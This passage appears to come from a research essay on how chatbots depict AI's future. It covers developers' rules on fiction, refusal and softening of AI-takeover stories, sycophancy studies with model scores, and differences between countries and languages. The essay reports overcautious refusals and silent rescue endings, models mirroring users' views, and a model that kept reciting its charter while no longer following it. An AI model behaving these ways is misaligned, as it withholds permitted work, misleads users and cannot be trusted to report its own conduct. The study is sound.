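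Vara also questions what OpenAI means by objectivity. *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism* (2025), a notice from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, reports that she draws on the historian Lorraine Daston. In a passage Vara cites, Daston and Peter Galison compare objectivity to a contraption soldered together from mismatched parts, rather than a sculpture cast in one mould. If they are right, an instruction to "be objective" leaves the developer a lot to decide.

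The Atlantic article begins with an email from a relative of Vara's who had heard about an interview in which she criticized AI. The email praised her for thoughtfully balancing AI's benefits, and its style convinced her that a chatbot had written it. It is a good example of the harm she has in mind, since it attributed to her a sunnier view of AI than she had expressed. But it is poor evidence about the effect of the passage on optimism. It arrived in the summer, before the September update, so the published wording can't have caused it unless OpenAI was already training its models along those lines. The relative may also have asked for something complimentary.

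The criticism of the wording is stronger, because "consistently" is a contestable claim about history. Technology has also done harm, and its rewards have been unevenly distributed. If a model's forecasts assumed the claim was true, every earlier technology would count as a reason to expect AI to turn out well. Under OpenAI's own rule on objectivity, that should be one view among several.

In OpenAI's defence, it tells the model in the same passage not to "sugar-coat things or overly soften its responses". In the example that follows, a user struggles to draw faces, and OpenAI approves of an answer that suggests exercises but objects to one that tells the user they are probably better than they think. This is optimism about what a person can do next, which is compatible with a very gloomy forecast, whereas the sentence about technology is optimistic about the course of history. A model trained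 on both might learn either kind of optimism.

Researchers could test part of this with a small experiment. They could give one model the passage as an instruction in one set of runs, omit it in another, and compare a few hundred histories of AI from each. Histories of an unrelated subject, such as antibiotic resistance, would again serve as a control. The experiment would measure the effect of including the passage in a prompt, which could differ from the effect of training on it.

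OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) begins with the belief that wide access to AI will help people solve hard problems, and contrasts this with a future in which a few people control the technology or keep its benefits. Because this bad future is partly about who controls AI, a model could write many warnings of that kind and still seldom write about machines that escape human control.

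### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on separate rules. It describes refusing to engage with fiction or hypothetical questions, and adding needless caveats, as excessive caution. Role-play that a user has set up does not count as lying. When a story calls for potentially dangerous information, Claude should weigh the value of the creative work against the possible harm. A story about AI takeover is acceptable on these terms, and the main limit, as at OpenAI, is on details that a reader could use to cause harm.

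The constitution also discusses fictional AIs, but mainly to guide how Claude itself behaves. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as a new kind of entity that can differ from the AIs in stereotypes and stories. This doesn't require Claude to write nicer AI characters.

Anthropic describes a good future in which people and AIs work together to end old diseases and answer deep questions about the universe. It also counts a global takeover, either by AIs that have escaped control or by a group of people using AI, among the worst possible outcomes. The document contains both a hopeful future and a short version of the AI-risk canon's catastrophe, so training on it would not simply teach a model that AI turns out well.

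### From the rule to the answer

A published rule can fail to affect an answer because training is imperfect. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The public version of the Spec may also leave out some details.

A developer that builds a storytelling app on an OpenAI model can add its own instructions, which take priority over the user's and which the user may never see. If the app is for children, those instructions might forbid any story in which people die. A user who asked for a story about a machine uprising would then get a happy ending and might wrongly attribute it to OpenAI's tuning.

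Researchers have to collect a model's stories to find out what it writes, because asking it about its rules isn't enough. In the trading experiment by Baines and colleagues, a model kept stating its charter correctly after it had mostly stopped following it. A chatbot may add a rescue despite replying that it will write any dark story, or write about extinction one conversation after replying that it can't.

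### Four ways to avoid the requested ending

Suppose a user asks for a story in which an AI wipes out humanity. A model that is reluctant to write it could respond in at least four ways, each illustrated here with an invented sentence:

- **Outright refusal:** "I can't write a story about the extinction of humanity."
- **Vague harm:** "By spring the system had changed everything, and the old world was gone."
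- **A rescue ending:** "With nine seconds left, Teresa found the override, and one by one the cities lit up again."
- **An appended caution:** "This story is fictional, and researchers are working hard to keep AI safe."

Vague harm and a rescue ending soften the catastrophe by making it less detailed or less final. An appended caution leaves the story as dark as it was but changes the reader's final impression. Researchers who combine these three with refusal in one "reluctance" score would treat a complete story that ends with a caution as equivalent to no story at all.

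OpenAI's rules are stricter about some of these responses than others. If the model has to leave something out, it should normally explain this briefly, without lecturing the user, and then provide as much of the rest as it can. OpenAI calls this safe completion. In one example, a user of an app that permits only metric units asks for the distance to the sun in miles. In the approved answer, the model says it can't use miles and then gives the distance in kilometres. OpenAI marks an answer that gives kilometres without comment as misleading. A silent rescue is similar because the user requested one ending and received another with no explanation.

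Some stories look softened because they are well written. Horror often keeps the worst events out of sight, and a 200-word story has no room to describe the collapse of every government. A rescue counts as softening only if the user specified that humanity loses. One way to set a baseline is to have people write from the same prompts and count how often their stories are vague about the catastrophe or avert it.

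To test whether a model avoids extinction endings because they involve AI, researchers could change only the cause of the extinction, from an AI to an asteroid or a natural plague. If the model avoids the ending in 30% of the AI stories and 29% of the asteroid stories (invented figures), it avoids extinction in general. If the asteroid figure is 5%, the subject of AI probably matters.

Discarding refusals also distorts the count of endings. Suppose a model receives 100 requests, refuses 20, and writes 60 stories that end in catastrophe and 20 in which humanity is rescued. Catastrophes make up 75% of the stories, but only 60% of the requests produced one. If refusals are left out, a model that refuses more often could seem more likely to write dark fiction.

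### Leaving out the recipe

It makes sense to keep some details out of stories, because weapon-making instructions are just as usable when a character in a novel reads them aloud. OpenAI therefore bans such instructions at the root level, with no exception for historical or informational questions. In its example, a user asks for instructions in iambic pentameter on how to mail someone anthrax. The approved answer is in verse but omits the steps.

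Propaganda raises a similar problem, because a recruitment pamphlet inside a novel can still recruit people if someone copies it out. OpenAI forbids material that promotes violent extremism, even with a disclaimer, but allows an explanation of how such pamphlets persuade their readers. If a novelist invents a cult that helps a machine exterminate people, this rule might stop a model from writing the cult's full manifesto. The novel could instead show a lonely character reading the manifesto and deciding to join.

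A story about an AI catastrophe rarely needs the details that developers' rules forbid. For example, a story could say, "For two years the system had given the hospitals good advice, so when people began to fall ill, nobody questioned its order to keep the wards open." That sentence has a cause, a failure of oversight and a terrible result, and nobody could use it to hurt anyone. The race ending of "AI 2027" doesn't need laboratory instructions either.

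Leaving out the technical steps does make a scenario weaker as a forecast, because whether an AI could carry out a particular attack may depend on them. A specialist who doubts the attack would need to examine those steps somewhere more suitable than a public chatbot. For most other readers, a scenario is more useful if it explains who trusted the system, what warnings they had and why they did not stop it.

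If a story leaves out deaths the user asked for, or a collapse happens in one sentence with no cause, that might be evidence that the model avoided the catastrophe. Anyone coding stories for softening should not count a missing recipe as such evidence.

### Playing the villain

A model can agree to write a takeover story and still write it badly if it can't create a convincing antagonist. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well models played characters at four moral levels, from virtuous heroes to villains. The less moral the character, the less faithfully the models played it. They had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and tended to replace subtle malice with open aggression. General chatbot ability was a poor predictor of how well a model played villains, and some models with heavy safety training did especially badly.

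This matters more for AI villains than for most others, because the takeover in the AI-risk canon depends on deceit. Agent-4 in "AI 2027", for example, would be a much less interesting character if it openly threatened its programmers from the start. A model that turns manipulation into shouting could therefore write a robot uprising more easily than the kind of takeover that worries safety researchers. The resulting story would be violent but make the danger look easy to spot.

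The study examined role-play with characters in general, so applying its results to AI characters is an inference. The results may still be compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that tuning reduced anger and other conflict in story continuations. A model could write fewer angry scenes by default and still fall back on anger when a prompt demands a villain, because anger is the most obvious way to show that a character is bad.

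Language models may write villains poorly for reasons other than safety training. Deceit is hard to write because the writer has to keep track of what the character knows, what the character pretends and what everyone else believes. Researchers could test this explanation by asking models for deceitful heroes, such as a spy who lies to protect refugees. If the models write these heroes well, their trouble with villains probably comes from the character's morality, but if they write them badly too, they may just be bad at writing deceit.

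### Whether newer models refuse less

Claims that chatbots refuse to write about AI takeover rest mainly on anecdotes. A user who receives a refusal may post it online, while the many users who receive their story have little reason to post it. A screenshot shows a single refusal, under instructions that the reader usually can't see. It doesn't show how often the model refuses, and the same prompt might have worked on a second try.

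The better evidence suggests that current models seldom refuse to discuss AI catastrophe. Models hardly ever refused Kauk's question about extinction, and all four chatbots in Business Insider's test answered too. But these were requests for estimates and analysis, and a model that answers them could still hesitate to write a long story narrated by the machine that does the killing.

OpenAI intends its models to refuse less. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February, promises users the freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", within limits meant to prevent real harm. In the October version of the Model Spec, OpenAI reports that its models from GPT-5 onwards give a safe completion instead of a flat refusal in most cases, whereas its older models typically gave a short refusal.

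This change makes refusal rates a poor way to compare old and new models. Suppose an older model refuses 20 of 100 requests for dark stories and writes the other 80 in full. Its successor refuses only 2, softens 30 and writes 68 in full. The refusal rate falls by 90%, but fewer users get the story they requested. These numbers are invented, and the successor might just as easily soften none. To tell softened stories from full ones, researchers would have to read each story to the end and check whether humanity survives.

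## Whether models mirror the user's view of AI risk

Two users might ask a chatbot for a history of AI from 2027 to 2040, one after saying they work in AI safety and worry a lot, the other after mentioning their new AI start-up. If the first history describes a catastrophe and the second a cure for cancer, the model may be showing sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want. No published study seems to have tested this with scenarios about AI, but there is reason to expect it, because many models mirror the user's opinion in tests on other subjects.

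### Changing the user but not the question

The standard test for mirroring keeps the question fixed and changes only what users reveal about themselves. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a widely used version in 2022. Each prompt gives an invented person's background and opinions, then asks the model to choose between two answers to a disputed question. According to *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023), the test covers 109 topics in philosophy, 17 in politics and 32 in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots.

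The NLP questions come closest to AI risk. They appear to be based on a survey of researchers, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. So the test probably includes that question, but the published scores combine it with many others.

Early results suggested that both size and tuning made models more sycophantic. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, report that Perez and colleagues found that larger models mirrored users more and that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not reduce this. Wei and colleagues found the same effect of size in Google's PaLM models. Instruction tuning made the smallest PaLM model repeat the user's opinion 26% more often. Most of the tuned models rejected false sums such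 as 1 + 1 = 956446, but tended to accept them when the user did.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, were also sycophantic when they wrote freely, praising an argument more if the user claimed to like it. Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

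That finding made preference training the usual explanation, but newer evidence points to earlier stages as well. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the opinion test on three small open models at each stage of training. OLMo 3 sided with the user 71.6% of the time as a base model, 79.6% after training on example answers, 81.8% after preference training and 93.5% at the end of training. The other two models finished at 91.7% and 93.5%.

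A model that ignored the user would still match the user's view about half the time by chance, for a score of about 50%. If a model mirrors the user on a share m of questions and ignores the user on the rest, its score is m + (1 − m)/2. OLMo 3's score of 93.5% corresponds to mirroring the user on 87% of questions, and its base model's score of 71.6% corresponds to 43%. Yang and colleagues left out replies that took no clear side, so these figures would overstate mirroring in a model that often declined to choose.

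A base model has no user to please, so its 43% needs another explanation. People who introduce themselves and their opinions in web text may often be writing among others who agree with them. If so, a base model that continues a worried researcher's post with more worry is predicting the document correctly.

### Results for current chat models

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, which covered 13 chat models and 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, vaccines and free trade. Another model played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. In one version the user repeatedly asked for the model's opinion over five turns, and in the other the user argued for a side without asking. A judge model classified the last reply, and the tested model was counted as sycophantic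 on a topic if it agreed with both the supporter and the opponent.

| Model | Sycophantic topics when asked for an opinion | Sycophantic topics in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.2 | 44.7% | 63.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
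| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |

Across all 13 models, the median was 50.0% when the user asked for an opinion and 78.9% in a debate. Each result comes from one conversation per user, so chance could have produced some of the labels. But a model that took sides at random would oppose both users as often as it agreed with both, and most models never opposed both in the debates. The debates mix sycophancy with persuasion, because the simulated user supplied facts and examples that could have persuaded a model of either side.

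The topic closest to AI's future was whether AI systems can be conscious. When asked for an opinion, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 leaned towards yes whichever side the user took, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 leaned towards no. In the debates, none of the four kept the same classification. This is weak evidence about scenarios, but it suggests that a model's stated view on a disputed question about AI can depend on how the conversation goes.

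*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 54 models from eight companies on everyday decisions and found that newer models were not clearly more or less sycophantic than older ones.

### Long conversations and unstated views

A chatbot can often infer a user's position on AI risk even if the user never states it. In *AI Pandering* (2026), simulated users with different political outlooks talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

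Effects are smaller in real conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers generated political explanations with and without each student's history, and the students rated how well the explanations reflected their own views. The history increased mirroring only when the model could infer the student's politics, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred politics at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

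If AI risk works the same way, a chatbot would probably do little to mirror the views of a student who uses it for chemistry homework. The effect would be stronger for someone who has discussed AI takeover with it every week, especially if the chatbot has a memory feature that summarises past conversations.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that models became more likely to adopt a user's position over ten turns of objections, especially when the objections drew heavily on personal experience. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, report that dropping an answer after an objection is largely absent from base models but present in every tuned version they tested. Yang and colleagues found the opposite on factual questions, where base models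 abandoned correct answers more often than the final versions of the same models did. Some of that may have been erratic behaviour, as their base models produced more malformed replies. In either case, a user who keeps objecting that a scenario is too cheerful may well end up with a grim one.

### Flattery, requested viewpoints and genre

Some differences between a chatbot's answers to two users are flattery rather than mirroring, because they affect the manner of the answer but not the forecast. A chatbot might tell a worried user that the question is unusually thoughtful and then write the same scenario it would write for anybody. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) points out that a model can seem to agree through its manner while arguing for something the user doesn't believe. *FIGS* (2026) similarly distinguishes acknowledging a person's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. For example,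 "I can see why this frightens you" acknowledges a concern, while "you're right that we have five years left" endorses a claim.

A user who writes "tell it as a pessimist would" has requested a viewpoint, so the model should produce a dark ending. But models may also treat an opinion as a request. Wei and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning causes this because its examples don't distinguish opinions from requests. Some cases are unclear even to a human reader. For example, a safety researcher who asks for a scenario might want the most likely future, or might want a disaster to use in a training exercise.

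A user's vocabulary can have a similar effect even when it reveals no opinion. In writing about AI risk, "takeoff" means a rapid rise in AI's abilities, so asking what happens after takeoff signals a genre, much as the first line of a document does for a base model. A sceptic who uses the word mockingly might get the same dark story as a believer, because the model would be responding to the word rather than to the user's opinion.

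### A test with three users

A small experiment could separate these explanations. Every conversation would end with the same request: "Write a history of AI from 2027 to 2040, following the course of events you consider most likely." The last phrase is important because the most likely course of events doesn't depend on who is asking. If the request were only for a story, a model could reasonably adapt it to the user's apparent taste.

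Before the request, the user would give one of three descriptions:

- **Worried:** "I work on making AI safe, and I'm worried about where things are heading."
- **Enthusiastic:** "I work on building AI products, and I'm excited about where things are heading."
- **Neutral:** "I work as a geography teacher, and I'm free this afternoon."

None of the three user descriptions contains jargon from writing on AI risk. Field's survey of experts could supply more detailed versions. The test would use each description in twenty new conversations with memory switched off, producing sixty histories. Someone outside the coding team would delete any remarks addressed to the user and shuffle the histories. Two coders would then record whether humanity suffers a permanent catastrophe in each history, without knowing which description it came from.

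These invented results show how to read the outcome:

| Catastrophes in 20 runs: worried | Neutral | Enthusiastic | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 2 | The model mirrors the user's view |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | No sign of mirroring in the endings |
| 12 | 3 | 11 | Mentioning work on AI darkens the story, whatever the user's view |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | The model reassures worried users |

A gap as large as 12 to 2 would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand experiments. Smaller gaps would be hard to interpret, because twenty runs per user are enough to reliably detect only a large difference, such as 50% against 10%. The result in the second row therefore would not rule out a modest effect.

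The first row is still open to doubt, since the words "safe" and "worried" might themselves suggest a darker genre. Researchers could settle this by adding a fourth user who says, "I've read all the arguments about takeoff and loss of control, and I think they're nonsense." If the model also writes many catastrophes for this user, the vocabulary is probably responsible. If the histories are cheerful, the model is following the user's opinion. Researchers should also use several wordings of each description.

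The same descriptions could be added before Kauk's question about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Kauk asked it without describing the user, so the 10% median is a neutral baseline. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) uses such a baseline for everyday advice. It first finds the position a model consistently takes when the user expresses no preference. The user then states the opposite preference without adding an argument, so the model has no new information to justify changing sides. A model that answers 10% to a neutral user, 25% to a worried one and 3% to an enthusiast would fail a numerical version of this test.

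### Agreement as a second opinion

Mirroring could be especially harmful in a foresight exercise, where participants explore several possible futures and may ask a chatbot to check their thinking. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) notes that people with personal problems often turn to AI for an outside or unbiased view. In its experiments on personal conflicts, sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were right and increased their trust in the AI.

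The value of a second opinion depends on how often the adviser disagrees with mistakes. Suppose a participant thinks a claim about AI has a 50% chance of being right. If a colleague who agrees with 80% of correct claims and 20% of wrong ones agrees with it, that chance rises to 80%. If a chatbot that agrees with 90% of correct claims and 80% of wrong ones agrees instead, it rises only to 53%. A participant who gives the chatbot's agreement the same weight as the colleague's will be 80% confident when only 53% is justified.

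The problem is harder to see in a group. Ten participants who each consult their own account could return with ten incompatible futures, all apparently confirmed by AI. Even if the AI agreed with nine of them, that would be very little evidence about the future. The overall effect on a group is uncertain, though. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that a sycophantic model makes people's choices less polarised, even though sycophancy itself makes them more polarised. Only 2.4% of the experts surveyed predicted this combination. Participants also found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, so people may notice mirroring when it is blatant.

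Organisers can reduce the risk of mirroring by collecting the model's scenarios before anyone describes their own view, from an account with no memory of the participants. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the phrasing of a message affects how sycophantic the answer is. In later questions, "How likely is it that companies lose control of their systems?" is therefore safer than "Companies are going to lose control of their systems, aren't they?" A participant who has already revealed a view can open a new conversation and present the opposite view with equal conviction. If the model agrees again, the group should disregard both answers.

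## Differences between developers, countries and languages

The same chatbot can describe different futures for AI depending on whether the user asks in English or Mandarin. Models from Chinese and American companies may also describe different futures, even in the same language. These differences could come from the training text in each language, each country's tradition of AI stories, laws on what chatbots may generate, or each company's tuning.

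These causes usually occur together. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region influences its choice of training text, the languages it supports and the moderation rules it follows. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may influence its answers more than it influences Claude's.

Most research on these differences measures political or moral opinions, so applying it to portrayals of AI's future takes some guesswork. A Finnish master's thesis that had chatbots describe the future is more directly relevant.

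### Descriptions of 2050 from three chatbots

Lantta (2025) collected 108 descriptions of the future for *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050*, a thesis at the University of Turku. ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 generated them in English on 22 January 2025. The prompt was "Describe a possible future in 2050", with "possible" changed to "probable" or "preferable" in two thirds of the conversations. Starting a new conversation for each description had produced texts that were too similar, so Lantta asked for three more futures within each conversation. Nine conversations with each chatbot produced 36 descriptions.

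The thesis is about religion and the "secular sacred", meaning non-religious ideas that people treat as specially important. Lantta checked each description for six themes. Two of them concern technology: digital humanism, the idea that technology should serve human values, and transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance people or overcome death.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
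| Descriptions with digital humanism (of 36) | 30 | 24 | 33 |
| Descriptions with transhumanism (of 36) | 26 | 21 | 20 |
| Total for all six themes | 139 | 78 | 130 |

The descriptions were mostly hopeful, and nearly all were optimistic about technology. In a typical passage, "strict ethical frameworks" would govern AI. Space colonisation was the most common transhumanist idea, while conscious or superintelligent AI appeared in very few descriptions. The AI-risk canon was therefore almost absent, although models' answers readily include loss of control when someone asks about an AI catastrophe. However, Lantta did not systematically code optimism or catastrophes, and no prompt asked for an undesirable future.

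The word "probable" produced the most dystopian scenarios but also, in Lantta's reading, the most faith in technology. Transhumanism appeared in 67% of probable futures and 50% of preferable ones, so the chatbots presented human enhancement as likely more often than as desirable.

Lantta included DeepSeek partly to see whether its known censorship would affect the futures it described, but DeepSeek did not stand out. The widest gap in the totals is between the two American chatbots, partly because Gemini wrote shorter texts. A researcher who had compared only Gemini with DeepSeek might have reported a difference between America and China. Gemini's low total looks very unlikely to be due to chance in Lantta's statistical test, but the test treats all 347 theme occurrences as independent, even though one description could contain six of them and each conversation produced four descriptions.

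### Separating the developer from the language

Lantta notes that Chinese prompts might have led to different conclusions. To find out, researchers would have to put the same request to each model in several languages, and to several models in each language. These invented results show why they need both:

| Histories of AI that end in catastrophe | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| American models | 40% | 30% |
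| Chinese models | 35% | 25% |

The full table shows a gap of 15 percentage points between American models in English and Chinese models in Mandarin, of which language accounts for 10 points and the developer's country for 5. Someone who compared only those two groups might attribute the whole gap to the developers. If the figure for Chinese models in Mandarin were 5% instead of 25%, there would have to be a further cause that affects Chinese models mainly in Mandarin, such as a filter for domestic users.

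The number of models matters as much as the number of languages. With three models from each country, a perfect split between the two groups would occur by chance one time in ten, and with five from each, one time in 126. Running the same few models thousands of times measures those models more precisely but doesn't make a chance split between the groups less likely.

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares one Chinese model with one of OpenAI's, so it can't show how Chinese models behave in general. But it includes both Simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China, and Traditional Chinese, the standard script in Taiwan and Hong Kong, so it can test whether text from different places matters within one language.

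*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of the full design. It tested five Chinese models, five American ones and one European one on seven topics in US–China relations, and has since been updated with newer models. Each model rated statements such as that a US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. Each also rated the reverse of every statement, so a model that agreed with everything would be scored as neutral.

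On a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US), the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American models +0.12. Switching from English to Mandarin moved all 11 models towards China, by an average of 0.84 points, so language mattered about as much as the developer's country. Portuguese, which Guey and colleagues added as a control, moved them by only 0.12 points, so most of the effect is specific to Mandarin.

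The gap between American and Chinese models ranged from 0.14 points on the role of the dollar to 1.50 on Taiwan. On technology and semiconductors, the topic nearest to AI, American models leaned towards the US and Chinese models were neutral. If the scenarios that models write follow the same pattern, the developer's country could affect who wins an AI race when a model writes a history of the 2030s.

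### Training text or tuning

Guey and colleagues think the language effect comes from training text, because it appears in models from every country. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that prompts in Chinese produce more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders than the same prompts in English. Across countries, it found that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This result is only a correlation, but state media can form a large part of the available text in a less widely used language. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

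The differences between developers may have another source in the tuning that turns a base model into a chat model. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared how seven small base models and their chat versions judged which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. Six of the base models were close to neutral in English. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from roughly even odds before tuning to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour afterwards.

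The title overstates the results. Tuning shifted six of the seven models toward their developer's country or region, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Mistral, the only French model, favoured France when prompted in French, but one model can't show what French developers do in general. Mistral also seldom gave either permitted answer in English, so its results in the two languages are hard to compare.

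All seven base models moved slightly towards China when prompted in Chinese, although one may already have had some tuning. This fits the idea that training text produces much of the language effect, while tuning produces much of the difference between developers. Researchers could test whether this also holds for stories about AI's future by having base and chat models continue the same openings in both languages.

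Web search can also make a chatbot's answers differ between languages. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that AI systems cited Chinese state-controlled outlets 2.5 times as often in answers to Mandarin prompts as in answers to English ones. A chatbot that looks up recent AI news before writing a scenario may therefore draw on different reports in each language, so researchers should turn search off or test it separately to make a fair comparison.

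### When a language effect isn't cultural

A model's answers in Chinese may not reflect Chinese opinion. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), ChatGPT simulated people from Nanjing and Hong Kong whose real attitudes to risk were known. The simulated attitudes were less accurate with Chinese prompts than with English ones, although most of the original data had been collected in Chinese.

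The language of a prompt can also change the emotional tone of a model's response. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found that English prompts produced more words for excited, positive feelings than Chinese prompts. English prompts also led models to rate calm feelings as more desirable, the opposite of what research on human cultures predicts. A model's story about AI might therefore sound more enthusiastic in English than in Chinese, even if the events are the same.

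Refusals can distort a count of endings, and refusal rates can vary by language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which Google's Bard chatbot, since replaced by Gemini, refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian and 19% when asked in English.

Differences between countries may be smaller when the subject isn't political. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models on two surveys of moral values with those of thousands of people in both countries. Both groups of models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced this only slightly. On the survey about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified, the Chinese models leaned towards American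 answers only about a tenth less than the American models did.

The other survey, on values such as loyalty and equality, is a weaker test of national values because even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The models' answers still leaned towards the Americans' much more strongly than the Chinese average did.

A story about a robot that cares for an elderly parent has more in common with these surveys than with questions about Taiwan. Chinese and American models might write such a story in much the same way but give different accounts of a race between Washington and Beijing to build the most powerful AI.

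### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which several ministries issued in July 2023, apply to services offered to the public within the country. Article 4, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, requires generated content to "adhere to core socialist values" and bans content that subverts state power or undermines the socialist system. *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* summarizes the same article and also lists bans on content that harms national security or social stability, or that promotes terrorism, extremism, violence, obscenity, or false and harmful information that the law prohibits.

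Article 4 could affect stories about AI, although it doesn't mention them. A novel in which a machine overthrows the government of an invented country seems unlikely to break the rules. The same plot set in Beijing could look like content about subverting state power, and a cautious company might block both stories. A model might also move the uprising abroad or let the government regain control in the last chapter. Researchers could test for these effects by requesting the same takeover story set in China, the United States and an invented country.

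*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* defines censorship as restrictions that companies apply because a government compels them. The reader of a softened story can't tell whether the company was obeying the law or following its own preferences. Researchers can investigate this by comparing a company's public service in China with a copy of the same model that they run themselves. The copy would lack any filter added to the service but would still have the restrictions that the company built in through tuning.

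China's legal requirement that language models reflect socialist values does not seem to have given Chinese models a distinctive outlook on every subject. Haslett and colleagues mention the requirement, but the Chinese models they tested still answered moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people.

### National traditions of AI stories

*Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023) collects work on how different cultures have imagined intelligent machines. According to the book's description, Hollywood's stories dominate perceptions of AI "in the English-speaking West and beyond". If so, a model trained on Chinese web pages has probably also been trained on Chinese reviews of films such as *The Terminator*, and national traditions will be harder to find in its writing.

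*Imagining AI* grew out of a project that ran from 2018 to 2022. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, each of the book's 25 chapters covers a particular region or culture. The East Asian chapters discuss topics as varied as emotional robots in Japan, economic development in South Korean AI policy, and Chinese philosophy and science fiction. Other chapters cover the fiction of the Indian writer and film-maker Satyajit Ray, Africa, and the Middle East, none of which fits easily into a division between East and West.

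When a prompt names a country, the model may not draw on that country's tradition. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, researchers asked GPT-4o mini, in English, for a "potential" story from each of 236 countries, and the results included national clichés. A request for "a Japanese story about AI" could produce an idea of Japan drawn from English-language writing. Researchers should therefore vary the prompt's language separately from the country it names.

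### A fearful West and a hopeful East?

Japanese and Western fiction each include both benevolent and threatening machines. This doesn't fit the popular contrast between Western audiences who fear intelligent machines and East Asian audiences who welcome them. The usual examples of that contrast are the Terminator and Astro Boy, the heroic robot child of Osamu Tezuka's Japanese comics. Counterexamples include *Beatless*, a Japanese work in which humanoid machines manipulate society, and the Culture novels, by a Scottish writer, in which benevolent machines rule.

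The evidence from language models does not support the contrast either. In Kauk's study, Chinese models gave slightly higher estimates of catastrophe than American models did, although that difference was uncertain. Scores in *OptimismBench* varied much more between models than between languages, and the American chatbots in Lantta's thesis described the future about as optimistically as DeepSeek did. These results are too limited to show that the contrast is false. Kauk and Lantta used only English prompts, *OptimismBench* did not cover AI's future, and Lantta tested only one Chinese model.

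Surveys of public opinion can't show whether models from different countries portray the future of AI differently. Even if people in China were more hopeful about AI than people in the United States, a Chinese model's portrayal might not be more hopeful, because the model learns from English text as well as Chinese and its developer then tunes it.

A proper test would have at least five American and five Chinese models write histories of AI from 2027 to 2040 in English, Mandarin and a third language such as Portuguese. Native speakers would translate and check the whole prompt, and coders would record what happens to humanity in each history without knowing which model wrote it. A claim about the East as a whole would also need models from Japanese and South Korean developers, since a Chinese model writing in Japanese can show an effect of the language but not of tuning by a Japanese developer.

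## Whether a model can be neutral about its own successors

American and Chinese developers all have a financial stake in AI. When a user asks one of their models whether AI will turn out well, a commercial product generates a forecast about the products that will replace it. If a drug company's employee predicted the side effects of the company's next drug, most readers would want to know where that person worked.

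The worry rests on three premises:

1. Somebody gains if people accept a particular picture of AI's future.
2. That gain can influence what a model writes.
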